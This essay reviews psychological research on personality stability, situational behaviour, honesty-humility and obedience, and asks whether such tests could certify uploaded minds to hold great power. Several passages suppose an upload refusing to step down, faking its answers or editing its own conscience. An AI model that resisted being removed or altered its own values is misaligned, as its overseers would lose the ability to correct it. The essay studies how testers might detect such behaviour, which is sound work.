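Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, followed 864 American adults aged 18 to 63 for three years, with about two thirds remaining at the end. Participants rated themselves on a short honesty/propriety scale, with statements such as "uses others for my own ends". The scale's stability over the three years was 0.68, the lowest of the six traits measured. Extraversion had the highest, at 0.84.

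Honesty scores from a short scale might look unstable only because the scale measures honesty badly. Dividing the three-year correlation by the one-year correlation gives a rough check, because measurement error lowers both by about the same proportion and so largely cancels. Over the two extra years, the result is 0.68/0.76 = 0.89 for honesty/propriety and 0.84/0.88 = 0.95 for extraversion, so people's relative honesty probably did shift more than their relative extraversion. If the same rates continued for ten years, the correlations without measurement error would be about 0.57 for honesty and 0.79 for extraversion, though three years of data are weak evidence for a ten-year figure. Dunlop and colleagues' higher figure for honesty covers only two years and comes from a longer questionnaire, so it does not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

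Thalmayer and colleagues also measured values directly, including how far people treat their own interest as the main source of good in life. Three-year stability on these scales ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The average person became less self-interested, at a rate of about one standard deviation per 52 years.

All of this evidence relies on what people say about themselves. *Longitudinal Stability and Change in the Big Six* also includes ratings from acquaintances, for a national sample of 858 American adults. Self-rated honesty rose with age. Acquaintances' ratings of honesty rose too, but the increase was not statistically significant. People may become more honest as they get older, or part of the rise in self-ratings may come from people thinking better of themselves.

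Bollich, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, measured stability using decisions instead of self-descriptions. In the 1960s, male Harvard students read 16 imaginary dilemmas in their first year and again in their last. In one, a company board member had to decide whether to share private financial information with a friend. The correlation between the two sets of decisions was 0.53, after allowing for measurement error. For the same students, the correlation was 0.70 for agreeableness and 0.69 for conscientiousness. Over the four years, the average student became more willing to help a friend at the expense of the rules, although students differed in how much they changed.

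Bollich and colleagues do not treat either favouring friends or following rules as the right choice, and for undergraduates there may not be one. But in a minister who awards contracts, favouring friends over rules is corruption. A certifier using these dilemmas would have found that the students' choices were less stable than their general personality, and that on average they shifted towards favouring friends, which is the wrong direction for public office.

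### Choosing the most honest one percent

Suppose a government tests a very large number of people for honesty and keeps the top 1 percent as candidates for uploading. If honesty scores follow a normal distribution, those people average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With a rank-order stability of 0.6, their expected average at a later test is

0.6 × 2.67 ≈ 1.6.

They are still unusually honest as a group, since a score of 1.6 is higher than about 95 percent of people's. But fewer than one in five of them would still be in the top 1 percent, and about one in forty would be below average. A government that installed one of them would probably have made a good choice, but if it installed several hundred, it should expect a few to be less honest than an ordinary citizen. If the stability were 0.2, as it was over fifty years, the expected average score would be 0.53 and nearly three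 in ten would be below average.

Part of this decline reflects luck on the first test. Anyone who scores in the top 1 percent is likely to be both honest and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. If the test has a reliability of 0.8, the group's real honesty on the day of the first test averages 0.8 × 2.67 = 2.14. So about half of the fall from 2.67 to 1.6 comes from losing that luck, and the other half is real change.

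Testers could remove most of the luck from an upload's score by testing the same saved state thousands of times. With a nearly perfect test and the same amount of real change, the top 1 percent would later average about 2.0 instead of 1.6. Some luck would remain if the engineers had saved the mind on an unusually good day, since every restored copy would begin in the same generous mood. They could deal with that by testing several states saved weeks apart.

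The harder problem is that the calculation assumes the average stays where it was. The full formula for the group's expected later score is

μ₂ + r · σ₂ · 2.67,

where μ₂ and σ₂ are the average and the spread of honesty on the later date, on a scale where the first test had an average of 0 and a spread of 1. For ordinary adults, researchers can measure μ₂ and have found that it moves slowly. For uploads holding vast power, μ₂ would be the average honesty of people in that position, and there is no such group to measure. The values of r and σ₂ are just as unknown. If great power lowered the average by two standard deviations while leaving r at 0.6 and σ₂ at 1, the most honest 1 percent would end up at −0.4, below the average person today.

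### From stability to certification

A defender of certification can fairly say that most published correlations are too low. *A Meta-Analysis of Normal and Disordered Personality Across the Life Span* (Ferguson, 2010) found that measurement error markedly reduces them. When both tests are equally reliable, the usual correction divides the raw correlation by the reliability, so a correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.75 if the reliability is 0.8.

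The correction can matter a great deal over short periods. *Personality over time a historic review* (Replication Index, 2021) applies one to an old study of people's values by a psychologist named Kelly. The corrected stability was between 0.96 and 0.99 over one year, and the ten-year estimates ranged from 0.68 for social values to 0.90 for religious ones. The ten-year estimates are roughly the one-year figures compounded (0.961 to the tenth power is 0.67), so a tiny yearly change becomes considerable after a decade. Social values, which are probably closer to concern for others, changed the most.

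Psychologists have looked for changes in personality after people move house, marry, have children, fall ill or retire, and have mostly found small effects that are hard to replicate. First jobs and first romantic relationships have somewhat clearer effects, but becoming a parent, which most people would call transforming, does not seem to change the Big Five much. This gives the defender another good argument, that traits which survive such events might also survive power.

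This argument deserves some weight, though less than it first seems to. A new parent still lives among people of about equal strength, needs their goodwill, and is subject to the same police and courts. Those conditions change little over most people's lives, and they may be what keeps many traits stable.

Longer studies would not show whether a person's good conduct depends on being held accountable. Candidate B from the previous section, who is fair only when accountable, could behave well for forty years, answer an honesty questionnaire truthfully at 30, 50 and 70, and get the same high score each time. A study of a thousand people like B would find perfect rank-order stability and no decline.

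The slow improvement in people's values may also depend on their surroundings. Thalmayer and colleagues expect adults to become less self-interested because families, religious traditions, workplaces and communities keep encouraging concern for others. If that explanation is right, an upload that nobody dared to criticise would lose some of that social pressure, and its testers could not assume that it would keep maturing.

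The medical students' scores are weak evidence that institutions can change traits. Their agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations in six years, twice the rise expected at the rate Dunlop and colleagues found in young Australians. Their conscientiousness fell by 0.25, while the Australians' rose by 0.23 in two years. Medical training might have caused both differences, but the studies used different questionnaires in different countries, and neither had a matched comparison group. The medical students may also have rated themselves as less conscientious because they were comparing themselves with hard-working classmates.

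The stability figures give firmer support to a more modest plan, in which engineers replace each copy with a fresh one from the tested state after a year of experience, as Shulman's proposal would allow. The corrected one-year figures suggest that a copy's values would barely drift in that time, provided that its surroundings were ordinary. A copy running fast would reach a year of experience in less calendar time. Even a trait that did not drift could be a poor guide to what the copy did on a particular occasion.

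An upload with access to its own software might also change its character on purpose. *Who wants to change and how?* (Thielmann and de Vries, 2021) discusses evidence that people particularly want to improve on desirable traits they lack, but that this is truer of some traits than others. A slightly dishonest upload therefore might not want to become more honest, and one that found its conscience inconvenient might want less of it. People have only slow and unreliable ways to make such changes, but an upload that controlled its own engineers could have them make the edit in an afternoon.

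## How well traits predict single acts

A personality score can stay stable for decades and still poorly predict what the person does on a given afternoon. Someone who is more honest than nine people in ten at both thirty and fifty may have told many lies in between, because the score summarizes thousands of occasions and doesn't show how the person acted on any one of them. Often this doesn't matter. For example, an employer who wants a careful bookkeeper can tolerate an occasional careless day. But a great deal might depend on a single act by a very powerful upload, such as whether it gives up its power when asked.

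### Honest in one place and dishonest in another

In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when it looked as if nobody would find out. In some tests the children marked their own papers, not knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. In others they worked on a puzzle that had a coin in the box. There was little overlap between the children who changed their answers and those who kept the coin, which is evidence against honesty being a single trait that shows up in every situation. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, looks back at studies including this one and puts the correlation between conduct in one situation and in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4.

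Other traits predicted behavior no better. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes how Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of 51 boys at a summer camp in the 1920s, including how much of the time each boy talked at the table. Newcomb wanted to know whether a boy who was outgoing in one of 21 situations was outgoing in the others. The average correlation was about 0.14, which shocked Newcomb so much that he eventually changed careers and went into social psychology.

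Mischel's 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, gathered decades of such findings and argued that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Many psychologists took it as an attack on the whole idea of personality. The dispute over whether the person or the situation matters more lasted over two decades, according to the W. W. Norton textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*.

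These correlations are too low to predict a single act well. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the typical prediction error by only about 5 percent, and Newcomb's 0.14 reduces it by 1 percent. A certifier who saw a candidate return one lost wallet would learn almost nothing about whether they would pad an expense claim.

### Averaging over many acts

In 1979 Seymour Epstein made the best-known reply to Mischel, arguing that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of how much history someone knows. The child who cheated may have had a headache, or sat next to a friend who cheated first. If researchers average many acts, such accidents tend to cancel out, and lasting differences between people become visible.

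An old formula, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, gives the size of the effect. If any two single acts correlate at r, then the average of k acts correlates with the average of k other acts at

r_k = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r).

With r = 0.15 and k = 50, this is 7.5 / 8.35, or about 0.90. With Newcomb's 0.14, averages over 21 situations would correlate at 0.77 with averages over 21 others. The correlations between single acts can therefore be low even if some people are more honest than others, as is commonly believed.

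To predict a single act, a certifier instead needs the correlation between the average of k past acts and one new act. Under the same assumptions, that correlation is √(r · r_k).

| Acts in the record | Correlation with an equally long later record | Correlation with one later act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

The values in the last column level off at √0.15, or about 0.39, however many acts the testers observe. Averaging removes chance influences from the record, but the new act has its own, and a single act can't be averaged. At this limit, the certifier's typical error is about 8 percent smaller than it would be without the record. Testers could easily reach the limit by restoring an upload from a saved state and testing it a million times. To get past it, they would need tests that resemble the new situation more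 closely than these acts resemble one another. The formula also assumes that the later act comes from the same pool of situations as the tests, but an upload with vast power would be acting in situations outside that pool.

Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, worked through a similar case in baseball, where people have strong intuitions about skill. Abelson asked how much of the variance in whether a major-league batter gets a hit, on one turn at bat, comes from differences in skill between batters. The batters' true averages have a mean of about 0.270 and a standard deviation of about 0.025, so the share is

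0.025² / (0.270 × 0.730) ≈ 0.003,

or about a third of 1 percent. The median guess among 61 staff and graduate students of Yale's psychology department was 25 percent. A manager who badly needs one hit, and looks along the bench for a substitute, has very little control over what happens next. Over a season the same small differences add up, and teams with better batters win more games. Abelson lists "repeated decisions by ideologically similar policy makers" among the other things that add up in this way. An upload that decided thousands of benefit claims would be in that position. When somebody asked it to step down, it would be in the substitute batter's.

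Shares of variance can also make a useful test look worthless. If one candidate has a 3 percent chance of refusing to step down and another has a 1 percent chance, the difference between them accounts for only about half of 1 percent of the variance in outcomes, yet choosing the second candidate cuts the risk by two thirds. Low correlations are therefore a bad argument against testing. The difficulty is in estimating those chances, which would take a record of how these candidates, or people like them, acted in situations of the same kind.

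### The spread and the pattern

Fleeson thinks both sides of the quarrel were right. In a typical study he describes, people carry a small electronic device for a few weeks and rate their recent behaviour several times a day, for example how extraverted or conscientious it was, on a scale from 1 to 7. One person's ratings vary about as much as that person's moods, and more than averages differ between people. *How Stable, Really?*, a 2022 review, cites later work by Fleeson and a colleague in which the typical person regularly showed most levels of most behaviours measured. Yet people's averages for one week correlate with their averages for another at around 0.9. If people reported five times a day, a correlation of only 0.2 between single moments would be enough to produce that.

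Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of behaviour with a stable average, and recommends using traits to predict trends. He also found that people differ reliably in how widely their behaviour varies, which a certifier might care about more than the average. Two candidates might both average 5 out of 7 for fairness, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. If their behaviour follows a normal curve, the first falls below 3 on about one occasion in 30,000 and the second on about one in 44.

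A distribution of a person's acts doesn't show when the worst ones happen, and they may not happen at random. Mischel gives the example of two people with the same average level of aggression. One is highly aggressive towards people he has power over and unusually friendly to people who have power over him, while the other does the opposite. Their averages don't show this difference, and references from the first man's former bosses wouldn't show his aggression. If he became a ruler, he would have power over nearly everyone he met.

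Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that such patterns are a large part of what personality is. They describe the patterns as "if … then" relations. For example, a child shouts if someone teases her but goes quiet if an adult tells her off. Their main evidence comes from another summer camp, for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. The researchers recorded how each child reacted in five situations: a peer teased or provoked the child, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult gave praise, a warning or a "time out" from the group's activity.

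They expressed each reaction as a distance from what was normal for the children in that situation, to separate a child's own pattern from the situation's ordinary effect. Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, and this step removes that difference. If the remaining variation were noise, a child's profile on one set of occasions would on average be uncorrelated with the same child's profile on another set. In their two illustrative cases, the profiles for verbal aggression correlated at 0.89 and 0.49. The first child was far more aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than others when a peer was friendly.

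Mischel and Shoda compare averaging behavior to studying climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but it is little help in forecasting the weather on a particular day. A certifier could do better with a candidate's if-then pattern than with only the candidate's average, because the pattern shows which situations to worry about. Repeated trials from a saved state would let testers map an upload's pattern in far more detail than 167 hours of watching a child allows.

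People's descriptions of their own character are a limited guide to how they will act in unfamiliar situations. Mischel describes a study that tracked college students' conscientiousness over a semester in the classroom, the dormitory, the library and other settings. Each student behaved fairly steadily within one kind of situation but varied a great deal from one kind to another. The students' opinions of their own consistency closely followed their steadiness within each kind of situation and had no relation to how much they varied between kinds. A candidate might therefore sincerely tell an examiner "I am always honest" and mean that they always respond to familiar temptations in the same way.

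### Cheating for five euros

Honesty-humility, the HEXACO trait, has the best record of predicting single dishonest acts. Experimenters usually test it with a private coin toss or roll of a die. The participant looks at the result where nobody else can see it and reports whether it was the one that pays. Anyone can lie safely, because an honest winner and a liar give the same report. The experimenters can't identify the liars, but they can count them. If p is the chance of really winning and d is the share of people prepared to lie, then

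share reporting a win = d + (1 − d) · p.

Suppose the chance of winning is one in four and 445 people out of 1,000 report a win. Then d is 0.26, which means about 260 people would have claimed the money whatever they saw, and 185 of the other 740 won.

Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, pooled 16 studies with 5,002 responses and estimated that 26 percent of people were prepared to lie. The figure was 38 percent among people one standard deviation below average on honesty-humility and 15 percent among those one standard deviation above. Each standard deviation increase in honesty-humility roughly halved the odds of lying. The other five HEXACO traits did not usefully improve the prediction. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, confirmed the link in another 1,916 people, using two paid measures of dishonesty.

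The questionnaire partly asks people whether they cheat, and one of its statements is about being willing to steal a million dollars if certain never to get caught. But the items on modesty and on indifference to luxury predicted lying about as well as the items on fairness did. The link was also no weaker in studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the die roll, so people were not simply trying to match answers they had just given.

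These results are encouraging for certification because they concern conduct that nobody can check. Candidate B, who is fair only when others can hold B to account, would pass an audit but lie about the die roll. The questionnaire helps somewhat to identify such people, at least when they have no reason to fake their answers. A candidate for power would have a reason.

The warning is weak, however. The figures from Heck and colleagues correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.27 between the trait and a single decision to lie, still within the limit Mischel pointed out in 1968. If their fitted curve holds at the extremes, about 6 percent of the people who score in the top 1 percent for honesty would lie for the prize, which was five euros in most of the studies. A government that used this questionnaire to choose candidates for uploading would get a group much more honest than the public, but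 could still expect a few liars in any group of fifty.

Five euros is also very little money. Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which the share of liars stayed about the same when the stakes rose substantially, which gives some reason to think that small temptations are informative about larger ones. But the prizes a laboratory can offer are far smaller than a national treasury. Klein, Thielmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the robustness of the association between Honesty-Humility and dishonest behavior*, point out that most earlier research neglected how the situation might alter the trait's effect.

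How well honesty-humility predicts lying may depend on the kind of lie as well as the size of the prize. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2023), in *Cheating to benefit others?*, note that the trait's definition gives reason to expect weaker prediction when a lie helps somebody else, particularly somebody in need. A ruler who deceives the public usually believes, or says, that it is for the public's good. Somebody with a high score who would never lie for personal gain might still tell that kind of lie.

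Testers would have trouble repeating the experiment on an upload, because it relies on the participant believing that nobody can see the die. An upload that knew it was software would know that its testers could read the die, and perhaps many of its thoughts, from the machine's memory.

### Whether people have virtues

From the late 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used this research, and related experiments in social psychology, against the tradition of ethics that goes back to Aristotle. Their target was what Doris calls a global character trait. A person with global honesty is honest time after time in the same sort of situation, and is also honest across very different situations, including those that make honesty difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out their argument roughly as follows:

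1. If most people had the traditional virtues or vices as global traits, careful experiments would show most people behaving accordingly.
2. Careful experiments do not show this.
3. Therefore most people do not have them.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly about helping. In one experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 percent tried to help, but only 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise did. In another, 88 percent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 percent of those who had found nothing. Later researchers had trouble repeating the dime result, though many other studies have found that mood affects helping. Harman and Doris argue that a compassionate person's help should not depend on things as trivial as a found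 dime or a stranger's reaction. They also relied on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience.

Doris allows that a few people may be truly virtuous, but he thinks most have local traits, such as honesty in the courtroom or courage at sea, each reliable within a narrow range.

Critics dispute both how typical the laboratory results are and what explains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them, which makes the laboratory results look less typical, although on average fewer than four of about 16 bystanders did so. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver accept that many people fail to act in these experiments but attribute this to fear of embarrassment, a motive that people badly underestimate. If they are right, the effect of power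 is hard to predict. A ruler whom nobody could embarrass might be quicker to help in an emergency, but might also be quicker to do things that embarrassment now prevents.

The most popular defence of Aristotle is that he never thought virtue was common. He wrote that most people avoid doing wrong because of the penalties, and a theory of what a good person is like can be right even if few people are good. Certification could still work too, because an examiner with millions of applicants needs to find only one good person. But the examiner has to recognise that person, and someone with a dozen local traits that happened to cover everything in the examination would get the same marks.

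As Doris explains in *Character and Consistency*, virtue on the Aristotelian view is supposed to give assurance about what a person will and won't do, whether the circumstances are easy or excruciating. Aristotle thought that courage shows itself in the most terrifying crises. People would want much the same assurance from the character of a powerful upload. On this view, easy tests are poor evidence of virtue, even though testers can most easily run them in large numbers.

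Miller (2023) thinks the four categories into which many Aristotelian philosophers sort people are too simple to fit what psychologists have found in the past fifty years. He suggests most people have mixed traits. A mixed trait is global, meaning it operates across many kinds of situation, but it combines good dispositions with bad ones and is neither a virtue nor a vice. Someone might be strongly disposed both to relieve other people's distress and to avoid looking foolish, and would then help or not depending on which disposition the situation brought out.

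Mixed traits are more useful to a certifier than local ones because they carry over from one setting to another. If testers knew all of a candidate's dispositions and what triggers each one, they could predict some conduct they had never seen. But a long run of good behaviour would not prove that a trait is good, because the tests could have mostly triggered the good dispositions in a mixed trait.

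### Giving up power when asked

The best way to test whether an upload would hand back power is to give it some and ask for it back. Testers could put a candidate in charge of a simulated company, let it get used to the job, and then ask it to step down. They could then restore its saved state and repeat the trial with a different company and a different reason for asking. People behave fairly consistently within one kind of situation, so fifty such trials should predict the next one much better than fifty assorted tests of honesty would.

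They would predict the real request equally well only if the candidate experienced it as the same kind of situation. Mischel and Shoda think this depends on how the situation feels to the person in it, so criticism can set off the same reaction in a bowling alley as in an office. A defender of certification could argue that the real request might combine two features, being asked for something one would like to keep and knowing that nobody could insist. People often meet this combination on a small scale, for instance when they find a wallet on an empty street. If size makes no difference to the candidate, the request to step down is an "if" that the testers have already observed.

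If scale affects conduct, people who observe a candidate only at human scale haven't seen that effect, and the rest of the candidate's behavior doesn't show what it would be. At a summer camp, a child's reaction to teasing poorly predicted the same child's reaction to a warning, although both were unpleasant and happened every week. Restoring the candidate's state during testing wouldn't solve this problem either. Mischel and Shoda expect conduct to change when the situation does, "even if the personality system were to remain entirely unchanged".

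Mischel and Shoda found out which features of a situation mattered at the camp by asking children and staff to describe other campers and noting the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The children and staff could supply those conditions because they had watched the behaviour for weeks. None of the five situations the researchers chose put a child in charge of the camp, and nobody there could have said from experience what each child would have done if put in charge.

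## Conduct in situations without precedent

An upload that receives vast power will never have held it before, just as the children at the summer camp had never run a camp. It isn't clear whether character matters more or less in a new situation. Old habits might be useless where nothing is familiar. But people with no rules to follow and nobody to copy may have only their own character to go on. If so, tests in ordinary situations would understate how much character will matter later.

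### Strong and weak situations

Situational strength is the degree to which a situation makes clear what people should do and penalises them for doing otherwise. A red traffic light with a police car beside it is a strong situation. Patient and impatient drivers both stop, so their behaviour reveals little about which of them are patient. A stranger crying at a party is a weak situation, because guests have to work out for themselves what to do. Meyer, Dalal and Hermida divide strength into four parts in *A Review and synthesis of situational strength in the organizational sciences*: how clear people's duties are, how consistent those duties are, how far the situation constrains people's choices, and how serious the consequences are.

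Psychologists have long taught that personality matters most in weak situations and least in strong ones, where everyone does nearly the same thing and traits have little variation to predict. This would be good news for a certifier, since it implies that traits too faint to notice under close supervision would show clearly once supervision ended.

However, *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* (Cooper and Withey, 2009) found a gap between this claim and the evidence for it. *Situational Strength Interactions* (Keeler, Kong and colleagues, 2019) then reviewed 132 articles on work and organisations whose arguments implied that strong situations make people behave more alike. In the 100 articles that allowed a comparison, people mostly varied about as much in strong situations as in weak ones. Where the variation did differ, it was often greater in the strong situation.

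The idea has done better in experiments on cooperation, where each participant chooses between what pays them best and what is best for the group. *Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 25,670 people and found that strong situations did narrow the range of behaviour. Dishonesty for money may work differently. According to Li's doctoral thesis, *Unlocking Personality*, strong situations can widen the differences between people if they also give a trait a chance to show. A large bribe, for example, makes a decision serious for anyone but tempts a greedy official much more than an honest one.

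In *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, Judge and Zapata (2015) collected published correlations between the Big Five traits and job performance, and rated each occupation on how much freedom it allows and how much harm a mistake can do. All five traits predicted performance better in jobs with more freedom. High stakes weakened the prediction only for agreeableness and openness. Ruling a country combines great freedom with high stakes, and for agreeableness the effects of freedom (0.42) and stakes (−0.32) were similar in size and opposite in direction, so they might largely cancel out. These findings also concern job performance rather than ethical conduct, and a corrupt minister can perform very well.

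### When nobody knows how to behave

A weak situation, such as a party, can still be familiar, because most people have been to many parties and have their own ways of getting through them. Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt asked how people behave when a situation is both new and hard to interpret. Their answer is the strongest psychological case that character would carry over into power.

Caspi and Moffitt (1991), in *Individual differences are accentuated during periods of social change*, studied puberty in girls from a New Zealand birth cohort whose behaviour researchers had recorded since early childhood. Girls who had their first period early had more behaviour problems afterwards. This stressful change mainly worsened problems in girls who had already had them when they were younger. It therefore widened the existing differences between girls, although many people had thought of puberty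 as an upheaval that reshapes a girl's personality.

In 1993 Caspi and Moffitt turned this into a general theory. They argued that differences between people show most when somebody enters an unpredictable new situation, must act, and has no information about what would work. People then try to turn the strange situation into a familiar one. Suppose a suspicious man starts a job in a foreign country. He hears a friendly question as a trap and answers coldly. Within a month, his coldness has made his colleagues as unfriendly as he expected.

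According to the theory, people also do change when they have to act in a new situation where somebody discourages their old responses and clearly shows them what to do instead. In army basic training, for example, a recruit who argues with the sergeant quickly learns both that arguing doesn't work and what does.

The first upload to govern a country would have to act at once, with no predecessor to learn from and nobody able to tell it how to behave. On Caspi and Moffitt's theory, its character should then show more strongly than it ever had in the laboratory. This reverses the sceptic's argument, because the lack of precedent becomes a reason to expect character to decide what happens.

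Later evidence supports part of this. In *The Child Is Father of the Man*, Caspi (2000) reported on children whom observers had sorted by temperament at age three. At 21, those who had been impulsive and hard to control were still more impulsive than others and more often in trouble, according to themselves, people who knew them well and official records. This shows that differences can last through school, puberty and first jobs, but not that such changes make them larger, as the theory claims. The puberty study did test that claim, though only for one kind of change and one kind of bad behaviour. The researchers also could not choose which girls matured early, so something else about those girls' lives may explain part of the result.

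Even if the theory is entirely correct, it concerns differences between people, and a certifier also needs to know how good the conduct will be. Write a person's conduct as

conduct = m + b · x + e,

where x is their honesty score in standard deviations, m is the average conduct of everybody in that situation, b is how much honesty matters there, and e is everything else. Suppose that in ordinary life b is 0.3 and honesty correlates with conduct at 0.30. If a new situation doubles b to 0.6 and leaves the scatter in e alone, the correlation rises to 0.53, which is much better than psychologists usually manage. But m could fall at the same time, and a large enough fall would leave even very honest people behaving worse than an average person does today. Caspi and Moffitt's theory gives a reason to expect b to rise but doesn't say what will happen to m.

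The theory should also make a certifier less forgiving of small flaws. The girls whose behaviour got worse had shown signs of trouble years before, and an examiner might have dismissed those signs as too small to matter. An examiner could make the same mistake about a candidate for power who has a slight tendency to hold grudges. Power is also new only for a while. A ruler's first month in office is the kind of transition that Caspi and Moffitt had in mind, but by the thirtieth year the ruler has had plenty of time to learn what works.

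### Choosing people for extreme conditions

During the Second World War the Office of Strategic Services, the American agency for espionage and sabotage, tried to predict who would cope behind enemy lines. At first it had recruited haphazardly, often through friendships, and some of its people had proved incompetent or broken down. The psychologists who set up its testing programme had never been agents, and nobody had properly analysed what the work required. They therefore tried to judge the whole person, including motivation, emotional stability and the ability to get on with others. They aimed to rule out the clearly unsuitable before looking for the best.

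The staff's account, *Assessment of Men* (1948), describes a branch of the programme in Ceylon that assessed each group of recruits for three weeks. The assessors posed as instructors so that recruits would not put on an act. They watched the men learn Morse code, fire pistols, argue about politics over beer and spend a night in the jungle before walking back along a booby-trapped route. They recommended 61 of the first 90 recruits. The staff thought the exercises brought out clear differences in energy, leadership and getting on with others, but admitted it was "problematic" whether they had evoked behaviour relevant to the missions. Much of the course, for instance, involved navigating by compass, but a local agent did not need a compass in country he knew and would be in danger if the enemy caught him with one.

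When the agency's psychologists later compared their ratings with judgements of how agents performed, the correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5, depending on where the agent was assessed and who judged the work. Those figures are probably somewhat low, because the agency sent out few of the people it had rejected and some of the judges knew little about the agents' work. But even a correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical prediction error by only 13 percent.

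Antarctica gives a cleaner test, because wintering crews share an isolated station for months and can rate one another at the end. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues studied 657 American men who wintered there between 1963 and 1974. During screening, the men had filled in questionnaires on their background, personality and social needs. Their answers, together with crew size and the harshness of the station, explained 9 to 17 percent of the variation in how well they did, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. Traits predict about as well in ordinary life.

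Men who were low in conscientiousness and extraversion tended to do better, as did men who wanted little affection from others. This is more surprising, since almost any employer would prefer a conscientious candidate. A small station in the dark offers few people to talk to and few chances to do things properly, so a man who badly needs either will probably have a hard winter.

Researchers preparing for long space missions have since sealed people into mock spacecraft. In the longest such experiment, which ended in Moscow in 2011, six men spent 520 days on a simulated trip to Mars. Mathias Basner and colleagues found that two of the men accounted for 85 percent of the crew's reported conflicts. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, while two others showed no signs of distress. Caspi and Moffitt would have expected men under the same unusual strain to differ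 this much. Yet the selectors had examined and passed all six. A situation can bring out large differences between people even when no one could have predicted how each of them would react.

### Good traits and harmful orders

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited ordinary Americans for what they thought was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to shock another man for every wrong answer and to increase the voltage each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers heard him cry out and demand to be released. In the best-known versions, about two thirds of the volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Milgram was certain that obedience had "a complex personality basis" but admitted he had not found it.

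In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) studied 76 adults from the Paris area who believed they were filming a pilot for a television game show. A well-known weather presenter played the host. Each participant asked a contestant 27 questions and punished wrong answers with shocks that rose to 460 volts. The contestant grunted, then screamed and begged to stop, and finally went silent. If the participant hesitated, the host insisted up to five times that they go on.

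In the standard version, 81 percent obeyed to the end. When a production assistant ran onstage and called the game immoral, 74 percent still obeyed to the end. When the host left early and left the players to continue alone, only two of seven went to the end.

Eight months later, an interviewer telephoned 66 of the participants for what seemed to be an opinion poll and gave them a Big Five questionnaire. Agreeable people had given stronger shocks (a correlation of 0.26), and so had conscientious people (0.34). The other three traits made almost no difference. Bègue and colleagues had expected this result, because agreeable people dislike upsetting others and go along with others' expectations, while conscientious people have a strong sense of duty. The host was the person participants could see in the studio, and their duty was to finish the game.

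The study is small, so the true correlation for agreeableness could be anywhere from nearly zero to almost 0.5. Taking part might also have affected how people later described themselves. Other research on personality and obedience is mixed. Milgram and a colleague found that fully obedient volunteers scored higher on a measure of social responsibility. In a more recent experiment, where participants could refuse an unethical request and report it, none of the standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't.

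If the French result is roughly right, a government could make matters worse by selecting people for these traits. With a correlation of 0.34, the top 1 percent for conscientiousness would be about 0.9 standard deviations more obedient than the average person. With the lowest correlation that fits the data, 0.11, they would still be 0.3 standard deviations more obedient. A single upload ruling a country might have nobody to obey, but copies of the same mind could staff its army and police, as in Shulman's superorganism, and then it would matter a great deal whether they refused a terrible order.

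Agreeableness and conscientiousness are good traits in ordinary life partly because most of the people an agreeable person tries to please want reasonable things, and most of the jobs a conscientious person insists on finishing are worth finishing. Those facts can change while the traits stay the same. Testers could check for this by testing candidates with something like Milgram's experiment, but only because Milgram had already thought of it. When he described the procedure to a group of psychiatrists, they predicted that about one person in a thousand would continue to the end.

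### How well people forecast themselves

Milgram also asked 110 people, including those psychiatrists, what they would do themselves. Every one of them expected to stop before the end.

People make the same kind of mistake about much smaller things. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale. Eighty-three percent said they would, and the students guessed that 56 percent of their peers would. When the sale came, 43 percent did. The students predicted others' behavior much more accurately than their own, probably because they judged others by what people usually do and themselves by their good intentions.

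Courage is just as easy to overestimate. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them sexually harassing questions, and 68 percent said they would refuse to answer at least one. When an interviewer asked the same questions of women who believed they were applying for a real job, all of them answered every question. The women who imagined the interview expected to be angry, but those who went through it were more often afraid.

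A candidate who sincerely promises to give power back has told the certifier little beyond their intentions. If the candidate is an upload, testers could at least measure how far its predictions of its own behavior go wrong. They could ask what it would do in some event, stage the event, compare its behavior with its prediction, then restore the saved state and repeat this with hundreds of other events. If it was half as generous as it predicted, they could discount its later promises accordingly. But they could only work out the discount for events they could stage convincingly.

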